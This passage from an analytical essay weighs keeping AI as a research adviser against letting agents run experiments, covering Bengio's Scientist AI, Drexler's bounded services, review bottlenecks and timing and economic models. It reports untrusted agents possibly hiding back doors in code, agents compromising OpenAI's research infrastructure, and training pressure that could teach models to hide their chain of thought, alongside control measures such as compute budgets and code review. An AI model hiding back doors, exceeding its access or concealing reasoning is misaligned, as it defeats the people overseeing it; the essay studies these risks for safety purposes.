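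Research offers far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the proposal includes a second model that generates promising ones. To train it, the Scientist AI picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory according to its probability, and simulates an outcome that the theory would predict. A network learns to estimate information gain from many of these simulated trials and is then used to train the generator. This training requires no real experiments, and people choose which ones to run afterward.

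For AI research, Bengio and his co-authors have a narrower aim than "accelerate" suggests. They want a Scientist AI to help answer whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They argue against using an untrusted agent for that work because it might propose code with back doors (hidden ways to get control later) that people could not detect. They do not estimate how fast a company could improve its models with a Scientist AI's help. Their best-known example of progress without agents is protein structure prediction, where scientists had already collected the data. That example gives little idea of how a Scientist AI would do in a field whose researchers must keep producing new data.

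### Who acts, and what has to stay honest

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the part of an AI system that acts can be separate from the part that has to stay honest. The honest part, called the Predictor, only assigns probabilities. Ordinary program code around it, or people, can search, call tools and choose actions by rules that anyone can inspect. This is a good answer to the objection that a competitive system has to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds. But it also means that Scientist AI isn't necessarily an adviser. With suitable code around the Predictor, the system could start experiments rather than only advise.

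The same paper gives a formal argument for an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would lead to serious harm even after a safety filter has checked them. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand.

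Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together. To hide a back door in a company's next model, for instance, the Predictor might have to underrate the danger of dozens of code changes and give a consistent account of each. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. The bound is only as reliable as these structural arguments, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

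Paleka expects companies to teach models research taste by rewarding them for ideas that work out in experiments. The ban on rewarding consequences rules this out for the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that training it this way would take it outside their safety argument. The Predictor could still learn from experiments, since the company may add the results to the data for a later training run. Nobody has shown whether this would produce taste as good as direct practice would. If it doesn't, a company that adopts Scientist AI loses some quality of advice as well as some speed.

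Critics doubt the design on other grounds. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that the system would fall into the same alignment failures as agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) challenges the suggestion that one Scientist AI should propose experiments while another checks them for danger. If the design is trustworthy, the purpose of the second system is unclear. A reasonable reply is that an honest system asked for the most informative experiment might name a dangerous one, because information gain takes no account of harm. The critique is stronger when the Scientist AI is meant to guard a more powerful agent, since the paper's theorems imply that it could not reliably block every harmful prompt. And if the Scientist AI and the agent were equally capable and cost about the same to run, a company would have no reason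 to use the untrusted agent. This last point supports the case for AI as an adviser, but it assumes a Scientist AI that can match the best agents.

No such system exists yet. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Training one from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Canada and Germany have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but that is still far short of the cost. Critics fear that the project will finish too late to matter. Bengio, the leading advocate of AI without agency, also told Wiblin that the world wants agents and that he is now designing an agentic version, which would choose actions by using the Predictor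 to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely.

In the meantime, Bengio has asked companies not to use untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI systems. This is stricter than limiting AI to an advisory role, because an adviser can do design work entirely in text. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for a slowdown and wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He would therefore see slower AI research as a benefit of the advisory role, and a precise measurement of the lost speed would not change his mind. That measurement would matter a great deal to a company that wants to keep up with its rivals and would accept an advisory role only if it slowed research slightly.

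### Advice that nobody reads

Both versions of the case assume that a person does something useful between the AI's suggestion and the action. If a researcher launches forty of the AI's plans every morning without reading them, the AI is an adviser in name only, even though the company's records show a person starting every run. Good advice makes this more likely, because a researcher who has read two hundred sound plans will probably skim the next one.

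The arrangement could even be riskier than open access, because code that the researcher launches from her own account may run with her permissions. Those permissions could allow much more than the locked workspace a careful company would give an experimenter.

One answer from defenders of the advisory role is that people can review code selectively. A small experiment in a sealed workspace, whose code the team later deletes, needs little review, whereas a change to the shared training code affects every later model and deserves a close reading. This is sensible, but it relies on people spotting well-hidden faults, which reviewers can miss.

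Another answer is to make the adviser trustworthy enough that acting on unread advice does less harm. Bengio's group proposes that a second instance of the Scientist AI check whether releasing an answer could cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026), which is favorable to the design, recommends adding independent verification and operational controls. This may well be safer than relying on tired reviewers, but the company would then depend on the AI's honesty, which keeping the AI as an adviser was supposed to make less important.

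The remaining answer is for the company to request only the five best plans and read all of them. In the test by Bansal and colleagues, the best model's top-ranked idea captured about 70% of the gain from the best idea available, so five well-chosen plans might preserve most of the value of forty. But if the company has idle chips, it gives up trials it could have run, and the argument becomes that this loss is worth accepting, rather than that little is lost. To maintain that little is lost, someone would have to show either that reading the plans is quick or that the company could only have run five experiments anyway.

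A company can also check whether its researchers are really reading the AI's suggestions by slipping a known fault into a few plans each month and counting how many the researchers catch. The share of suggestions they reject is a less useful measure, since a low share could mean that the advice is excellent or that the researchers aren't paying attention.

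## The case for access to experiments but not to the main training run

A company could let its agents run small experiments without asking and have people handle only the steps that affect every later model. This is a middle option between having people read forty plans every morning and letting the agents run everything. A research agent would have the experimenter level of access, with a fixed compute budget. People would keep the power to change the shared training code, start and alter main training runs, and divide compute among projects.

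Suppose a team wants more worked solutions in the training data. A person gives the project, say, 2,000 hours of chip time. An AI agent trains a dozen small models, finds that only the geometry solutions help, and trains another dozen to find out why. The agent doesn't need approval for individual runs, but it has to ask for more time when the 2,000 hours run out. If the result looks good, a person reads the agent's proposal, adds the change to the shared code and decides whether the main run should use it.

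The compute budget has to be set per project, not per agent, because an agent can start subagents, and each would otherwise get a fresh allowance. The software that assigns jobs to chips also has to enforce the limit, since an agent that tracks its own usage could exceed it by mistake.

### Why most of the payoff might survive

The argument for access is strongest where research consists of many short rounds, and agents could still run all of those themselves. People would slow down only the large runs, which are few because chips are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's experiments use half as much compute each month as a main run, and that a person must start any run larger than 1% of a main run. At most 50 runs a month would then need a person, because 50 runs of that size would use all the compute. The same compute could supply 5,000 runs a hundredth of that size, which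 agents could start themselves. For any company, if B is the monthly experiment compute and s is the size limit, both measured as shares of a main run, at most B/s runs a month need a person. The company could therefore set the limit so that its people had only as many decisions as they could make well.

An incident that Anthropic describes shows how much an agent can do without access to the main training run. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it is probably not typical. But an agent limited to experiments could have done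 all of this, and only applying the fix to everybody's jobs would have needed a person.

People who work with coding agents already tend to divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic found that in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session has about four turns, and each request leads the agent to take around ten actions. These figures describe coding sessions rather than AI research, and the agent still makes about 30% of the planning decisions.

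OpenAI reported in September 2026 that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write, which fits its statement that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want people to keep a similar role. The Decoder quotes them as saying that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing".

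OpenAI's statement is about who decides, however, while the middle position is also about who acts. If a person's approval is only a message, an agent with an operator's permissions could start a run without it, but an agent without those permissions cannot.

A company can hold back its largest run without stopping everything else. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to assess its models' behaviour and validate its safeguards. Other research and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was responding to a security failure, not testing a permanent division of labour, so the episode is weak evidence about the drawbacks of the middle position over a year.

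### Drexler's bounded services

The idea of automating AI research without putting one agent in charge predates today's research agents. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought that a single machine that rewrites itself until it surpasses people, as many writers on AI risk had imagined, would be harder to build and would offer nothing extra.

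In Drexler's model, AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for model designs and designing chips. No task requires competence at everything, so a separate AI service can do each one with limited resources and in a limited time. The services produce better components for the next generation of services, so AI technology improves recursively although no system in the loop modifies itself. Drexler also lists ways developers can limit a service without understanding its inner workings. They can restrict the information it receives, control what it retains between jobs, train it for one speciality, and allocate its computing, for example by giving an experimenter a compute budget.

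Drexler expected people to be able to oversee this process without slowing it much. People who *participate* in research carry out steps themselves and can slow it down. Those who *guide* it set objectives and assess results, and those who *monitor* it watch information flows and resource use so that they can intervene. Drexler saw no reason for guidance or monitoring to delay research, since both happen outside the research loop, and he treated participation as optional.

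He drew a different line from the middle position, though, separating basic research, which could run fast with little human involvement, from applications that act on the world. A main training run would presumably count as basic research, so this distinction gives no reason to reserve it for people. His remarks on strategy fit the middle position better. He wrote that the need for quick reactions in markets and on battlefields can push people to hand tactical control to AI, but that strategic decisions have higher stakes, depend less on speed, and leave people time to evaluate advice. By that reasoning, choosing the next small experiment is a tactical decision, while committing much of a cluster to one run is a strategic one.

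Drexler was confident about fast research because he assumed that basic research need not affect the world directly. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An agent can do that sort of damage from inside an experiment that uses very little compute, so agents given a compute budget also have to be isolated from other systems. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

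### Results that fail at full scale

Small experiments are useful to a company only if they predict the results of large ones. They often do, and companies rely on them. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying that researchers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run. The article gives Grok 4 as a cautionary example. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

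But small runs can also give wrong predictions. The result of Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, for example, did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A change may help a small model learn something that a large one would learn anyway. A setting that keeps training stable on a few dozen chips may make it diverge on thousands.

Researchers can guard against this by testing a change at several sizes and following the trend. Suppose a new data mixture improves the score by 5% in a run with 0.001% of the main run's computing, 4% with 0.01%, 3% with 0.1%, and 2% at the 1% limit. If the gain keeps falling by one percentage point with each tenfold increase, it will be 1% at a tenth of full scale and zero in the main run. An agent below the limit can run all four tests and extrapolate, but it can't check whether the trend holds over the last hundredfold increase, which determines the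 gain in the main run.

Someone therefore has to test at larger scale, and such tests are routine by Anthropic's account of how progress happens. Supporters of the middle position can reply that people should start these larger tests, and that there will be few of them. In the invented company, a test at a tenth of full scale uses as much computing as ten of the agents' largest runs, so there could be at most five a month. I find no error in the arithmetic, but supporters who reply this way concede that the agents lose their speed at the stage where failures are most expensive and hardest to foresee.

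An experiment's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Post-training starts from a model that has already been through compute-heavy pretraining, so an experiment that uses fairly little compute can produce a version that the company goes on to use. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can fine-tune internal systems continuously, without the distinct releases that outside customers would expect. A limit on compute alone would not prevent this. The company would also need a rule that no weights leave an experiment, even to power other agents, until a person approves.

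### Code that reaches the main run anyway

The more serious weakness is that an agent can influence the main run without having access to it. The run uses the company's current code no matter who starts it, and agents write much of that code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers the whole codebase, so the share for training code could be higher or lower.

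If the geometry result holds up, the agent turns its experiment code into a clean change to the shared program that prepares training data. A person reads the change and merges it. Two months later, another person launches the main run, which loads the program along with thousands of other changes. The agent's code has then helped produce the next model, although the agent had no access beyond its experiments.

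Withholding permission to merge still has some use, because it guarantees that somebody has the chance to review the code and that the agent cannot alter it after the review. How useful this is depends on how good the review is. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before the merge. When the company tried the tool on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a real improvement, but it would have missed the other two-thirds too. Drexler wanted diverse systems to check one another because similar ones may share blind spots, and a Claude model that reviews Claude's code is about as similar to the author as a checker can be.

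Faults in training can persist through several main runs even when people hold every permission. Companies generally try not to reward or punish a model for its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because that pressure could teach it to hide its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding an earlier, smaller error of the same type. OpenAI has also disclosed accidental grading of chains of thought. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out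 effects that are harder to measure.

This point holds whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. The person who approved each run did not catch the problem, and probably could not have caught it from the launch settings. Kwon and Casper argue more generally that once an AI system can call other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. The middle position removes some of those powers, but a company that adopts it would still need checks when code is merged as well as when runs are launched.

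### What a person would have to check

Before approving a larger test, the researcher has to find out whether the small result is real, and for that she needs to know how many experiments the agent ran. Suppose an agent tries 200 changes, none of which has any real effect, and chance alone moves each score up or down by about half a point (one standard deviation). The best of the 200 will look like a gain of about 1.4 points, which will impress a researcher who sees only that result. If she repeats the run from a new random start, the gain will on average disappear. So she needs the full list of attempts as well as the proposal, at least one repeat that the agent did not select, and the usual check for leaked test problems.

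Before merging code, the reviewer has to confirm that it does what the proposal describes and nothing else. Changes to grading, data filters, logs and permissions deserve the closest reading, because mistakes there can alter a model's behaviour while its scores stay the same. For the main run, people have to trace what information the reward function receives, agree on what would make the company stop the run, and make sure there are saved copies of the model to return to. After the launch, an agent could watch the run, but a person would have to make every repair.

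OpenAI's post doesn't include a count of its scale-up decisions, so the figures below are rough estimates for an invented company. The company has 1,000 research staff who each merge one change per working day, mostly written by agents, 20 days a month. One change in twenty affects training.

| Decision | Estimated number per month | Estimated time for each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
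| Start, extend, stop or repair a main run | 5 | 2 days | 0.5 |
| Put a tested change into the main run | 20 | 1 day | 1 |
| Approve a run above the 1% limit | 50 | Half a day | 1.25 |
| Merge a change that affects training | 1,000 | 1 hour | 6.25 |

That makes nine people, or just under 1% of the staff. Even if the estimates are too low by a factor of three, people could make these decisions without giving up much other work. However, the company would want its best researchers to make them, and their time is scarce.

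The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that only one change in twenty affects training. Somebody has to sort the changes, and a harmless-looking edit to a shared logging tool might affect the main run through a program that depends on it. If the company can't sort them reliably and people read all 20,000 changes, it needs 125 full-time reviewers. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the invented company had the same increase and review time grew in proportion, reading everything would take all 1,000 of its staff.

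## How much speed is lost when people carry out every step

Counting reviewers' hours measures the staff time that human control takes, but not how long research stalls while a finished experiment waits for review. A company with plenty of reviewers can still lose a lot of time this way, because some experiments finish in the middle of the night.

### One agent and one researcher

Suppose research proceeds in cycles. An experiment runs for *c* hours, and an AI agent then spends *a* hours reading the results and writing the next experiment. If the agent may launch experiments itself, a cycle lasts *c* + *a* hours. If it may only propose them, a researcher takes *h* hours to read each proposal and launch the experiment. If the proposal arrives when nobody is at work, it also waits *w* hours until the researcher comes in, and the cycle lasts *c* + *a* + *h* + *w* hours.

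Suppose the agent needs six minutes per cycle (a = 0.1), the researcher needs fifteen (h = 0.25), and she works eight hours a day, seven days a week. If each experiment takes half an hour, an agent that launches its own experiments finishes a cycle every 0.6 hours, or 40 a day. If the researcher launches them instead, a cycle takes 0.85 hours and can run only during her working day, so they complete about nine a day.

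If an experiment takes three days, the agent alone needs 72.1 hours per cycle. If experiments end at random hours, a third will end during the researcher's working day and the rest will wait up to 16 hours. The average wait across all experiments is 16² ÷ (2 × 24), or 5.3 hours. With a researcher carrying out every step, the cycle takes 77.7 hours, about 8% longer.

| Length of experiment | Cycles a day if the agent launches | Cycles a day if the researcher launches | Slowdown |
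|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 180 | 21 | 8.6 times |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 9.4 | 4.3 times |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 days | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.08 times |

A researcher who runs twelve-hour experiments one after another loses half the possible cycles if she has to start each one herself. Whether she launches the first in the morning or the evening, the results soon come in overnight, and the next run can't begin until she returns in the morning.

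For half-hour experiments, most of the speed is lost because people work only eight hours a day, which leaves two-thirds of the hours unused. The fifteen minutes of handling make each cycle only 1.4 times as long. A company that employed researchers in three shifts could complete 28 cycles a day without giving the agent any more access, provided that each shift knew the project well enough to take over.

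The 8% figure for long experiments is uncertain because it depends on when the researcher works. If she takes weekends off, a result that comes in on Friday night waits until Monday. The average wait then rises to about 15 hours, and the cycle takes 21% longer than the agent's. But she can shorten the wait by planning around her hours. A run that lasts almost exactly three days ends at about the time of day it began, so if she launches it at ten in the morning, she will probably be at her desk when it finishes.

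So far the model has included the researcher only as a delay, but she may also notice that a proposed experiment is pointless. If she catches every pointless one, and we ignore the few minutes the agent needs to write a replacement, she makes up for her delay on three-day experiments when one proposal in 14 is pointless. With half-hour experiments, more than three-quarters of the proposals would have to be pointless. Anyone who wants people to check plans before they run should therefore start with the long experiments, where a check adds relatively little time and a mistake wastes the most computing.

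### One researcher and thirty agents

Researchers at the leading companies often run several agents at once. If one researcher has 30 agents running half-hour experiments around the clock, they produce 1,200 proposals a day. She can handle 32 a day if each takes fifteen minutes. Reading them all would take 300 hours a day, the work of about 38 people, so the company would need more researchers than agents.

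With three-day experiments, the same 30 agents produce only ten proposals a day, and she finishes them in two and a half hours. Both cases assume the company has enough chips for all the experiments.

### Approving experiments in batches

The researcher can recover the lost speed by approving experiments in batches. If each fifteen-minute approval covered 38 experiments, her 32 approvals in an eight-hour day would cover all 1,200, but she would have only about 24 seconds to review each experiment.

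How much this matters depends on how she spends the fifteen minutes. Suppose she spends twelve recalling the project and opening the right files, and three on the experiment itself. Batching saves her the twelve minutes, but she still needs three for each experiment, so she can read at most 160 a day however large the batches are. The remaining gain, from 160 to 1,200, comes entirely from launching experiments she hasn't read.

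An agent that lists 38 experiments in advance can't use the result of one to choose the next. This is fine when it is comparing 38 settings of the same program, but it is a problem when it is tracing a fault.

The agent could instead submit a branching plan, in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, a plan five steps deep contains 31 experiments, of which only five will run. A plan ten steps deep contains 1,023. The researcher doesn't have to read them all if the agent is following a rule she can understand, such as "halve the range and test the middle again", and an ordinary program can carry out that rule. But when each choice takes judgement, she has no rule to read beforehand and can only approve a question, a compute limit and a deadline, leaving the agent to choose and run the experiments.

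A company can approve single experiments, short lists, branching plans or a whole night's work. Each successive option recovers more speed and leaves more of the choices to the agent. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. In the model, an agent that may act only during the 16 hours when the researcher is away completes about 27 half-hour cycles. The researcher launches another nine during the day, for a total of 36 out of a possible 40. The company recovers nine-tenths of the speed, but the agent acts on its own for two-thirds of every day.

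If she gave each of the 30 agents one approval a day, it would take her seven and a half hours, and all 1,200 experiments would keep running. She would know what each agent was working on but not which experiments it ran. That may be enough for many projects, though all 30 agents would then be experimenters.

### What happened when Claude began to run code

The model's numbers are invented, but Anthropic's records allow a rough comparison of the years before and after its AI could run code itself. The number of lines of code its engineers merged per person per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024, including the last two years, when they had chatbots that wrote short snippets for people to copy into their editors. The figure began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026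 it was eight times the 2024 level.

Anthropic links the first rise to the change from AI suggesting code to AI running it. If that is right, two years of suggestions had no visible effect on this measure, while letting AI run code raised it a great deal. This is probably the most direct evidence from inside an AI company that limiting AI to an advisory role loses much of the benefit.

However, the models improved at the same time. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were therefore less capable than later models, as well as being limited to giving advice. Nobody has measured how much a 2026 model would help if engineers still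 had to copy its code by hand.

Better models clearly explain part of the recent rise. Claude could already run code at the start of the six months to May 2026, yet its success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points over that period, to 76%.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The work was useful, but Anthropic would not have had an engineer spend four years on it, so counting it as four years saved is misleading.

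A coding agent that can run code mostly uses it to try a program, read the error and try again, in cycles that last seconds or minutes. Waiting fifteen minutes for a person slows these short cycles the most. Claude relied on a similar loop of rewriting, running and timing code when it sped up a small training program roughly 52-fold in an Anthropic test. But an agent can do much of this in the sealed workspace that even defenders of the advisory role might allow. The rise in 2025 is therefore good evidence for letting agents test their own code, but much weaker evidence for letting them run large experiments on the cluster.

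### How much faster the staff feel

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but finds the overall claim plausible.

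People can badly misjudge how AI tools affect their speed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which developers using Cursor, an AI code editor, believed it had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%. The agent in that experiment was much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the 39-point gap between impression and measurement is a reason to distrust any poll on the subject.

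It is also unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "four times" could mean that Anthropic would do as well without AI if all its employees worked at four times their normal speed. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This second claim is weaker, because last week's work included jobs that people took on only because AI made them quick to do. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the speedup in the first sense is about 1.55 times.

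Whichever figure is right, the poll compared working with Claude to working without AI. To find out how much of the speedup would remain if Claude only advised, Anthropic would also have had to ask about staff using the same model but running everything themselves.

### Trials of advice against action

No published trial appears to have compared AI researchers who get only chat advice with researchers who use agents that run experiments, with both groups using the same model. The closest is a small study of ordinary programming. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students each worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which completes code and answers questions in a chat panel, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code, in random order. The students fixed bugs, added features to existing software, or collected and analysed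 data from the web.

With the agent, the students' solutions were 35% more correct on average, and the students spent about half as much of their own time. Chen and colleagues attribute the time saved largely to the agent debugging by itself, setting up the software a task needed, and helping users check whether the result did what the task required. The two tools used models of similar strength, so better models cannot easily explain this difference, unlike the one in Anthropic's records.

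Still, none of the students had used a coding agent before, and the study dates from April and May 2025. Copilot also offers code completion, which a chat window doesn't. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Most importantly, every task was short. When a program runs for only ten seconds, handling takes up nearly all of the student's time, and the timing model predicts a large advantage for the agent in that situation. The study can't show what happens when an experiment takes three days.

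Larger studies compare the two kinds of tool less directly. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. An early assistant that only suggested code raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by about 40% with tools that only complete code, 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% when they added agents that work alone. Developers therefore produced far more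 code with agents than with completion tools alone, although some of the difference again comes from better models.

The amount of finished software rose much less. Code completion raised the number of releases by about 10%, and all three generations together raised it by 30%. Demirer and colleagues think that people slow the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other.

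A simple version of their model shows how strict this limit is. Let A be the AI's output and H the human effort at the next stage, give them equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), and set both to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. A company in this position gains little from making its agents even faster and much more from finding out which human step is slowing them down. The estimate comes from public software projects, and AI research may have different bottlenecks.

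A better trial is becoming harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were declining to join its newest experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who decline are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial likely understates the speed-up. METR also could not reliably time the work of people who ran several agents at once.

AI companies could avoid some of this by testing the effect of access, because researchers would keep their AI throughout the trial. They could randomly assign projects to agents that launch their own experiments or to agents whose experiments a person launches, and compare the results after a month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) already recommends that companies keep lists of what their AI systems have permission to do and track how researchers spend their time. With both records,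 a company could at least check whether its research sped up each time it gave its agents more permissions.

### Review becomes the slow step

Like Anthropic, an ordinary software company had trouble keeping up with code review, and a study of it shows in more detail what happens when AI writes more code than people can review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

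*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Developers' output jumped by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The paper's main estimate of the gain is a more cautious factor of 1.46, which comes from comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month to remove the effect of company-wide changes. The company did not assign the tools at random, and the researchers could not separate the effect of newer models from the effect of practice. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

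Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment doubled.

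These figures allow a rough estimate of how much speed the company would have lost by keeping up careful review. It merged 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a comment rose only about 1.7 times. If the company had insisted on commenting on the same share as before, and its reviewers could not have done more, it could have merged only 1.7 times as many pull requests, a little over half of what it did merge.

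He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common soon after AI-written changes. This suggests that the missing comments weren't worth much, but reversals and quick fixes reveal only faults that somebody notices early. A fault in training code may show up months later in a model's behaviour, and it may never be traced back to the code.

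Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read may be below 61%.

Some researchers at AI companies have also largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the paper that quotes him, proposes that independent auditors pick an experiment or a change to a training recipe and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they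 couldn't, work on it and on any release that depends on it would stop until they could.

In the timing model, this would remove the fifteen minutes from most cycles and add a long stop to a few. A company could let its agents run experiments all night and still have a reason to keep its researchers informed. But the audit doesn't save the researchers much reading. Someone who directs 30 agents and expects to explain their work next month still has to make time to understand it, even if the agents no longer wait for her.

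## Whether computing power or labour limits AI research

In the timing model, the researcher with thirty agents had as many chips as she needed, but a real company has a limited supply. If her 1,200 experiments a day need more chips than the company can spare, some will wait in a queue, and it hardly matters whether a person or an agent submitted them. The company can then learn faster only by running better experiments, which an AI system can recommend without permission to start them. But if chips sit idle because nobody has had time to prepare the next run, the company is short of labour, and agents that can prepare and start runs are much more useful than agents that only give advice.

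Much of the dispute over access therefore depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Economists have tried to measure this for AI companies, and the main attempt produced two opposite answers.

### A formula for compute and labour

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. The one that economists usually apply to AI research is

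Y = (0.5 C^r + 0.5 L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of research, C is experiment compute, and L is the combined labour of people and agents. All three start at 1, so the results are multiples of today's pace. Demirer and colleagues used a formula of the same form for AI output and human effort.

The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per worker when the elasticity is 2 and 0.5% more when it is 0.5. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

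Suppose agents multiply labour by 30 and compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9. Even unlimited labour would raise it only to 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of C × L, which gives 5.5. At an elasticity of 2, output is (0.5 + 0.5√30)², or 10.5.

If good advice doubles what the company learns from each experiment, the effect is the same as doubling C. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 1.9 to 3.75. At an elasticity of 2, it rises only from 10.5 to 11.9, because the company could already use labour in place of scarce chips.

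An AI adviser also saves people some work, though less than an agent that can act. The table uses invented figures to compare an advisory role that multiplies labour by 5 with access that multiplies it by 30.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory role (labour × 5) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Access (labour × 30) | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
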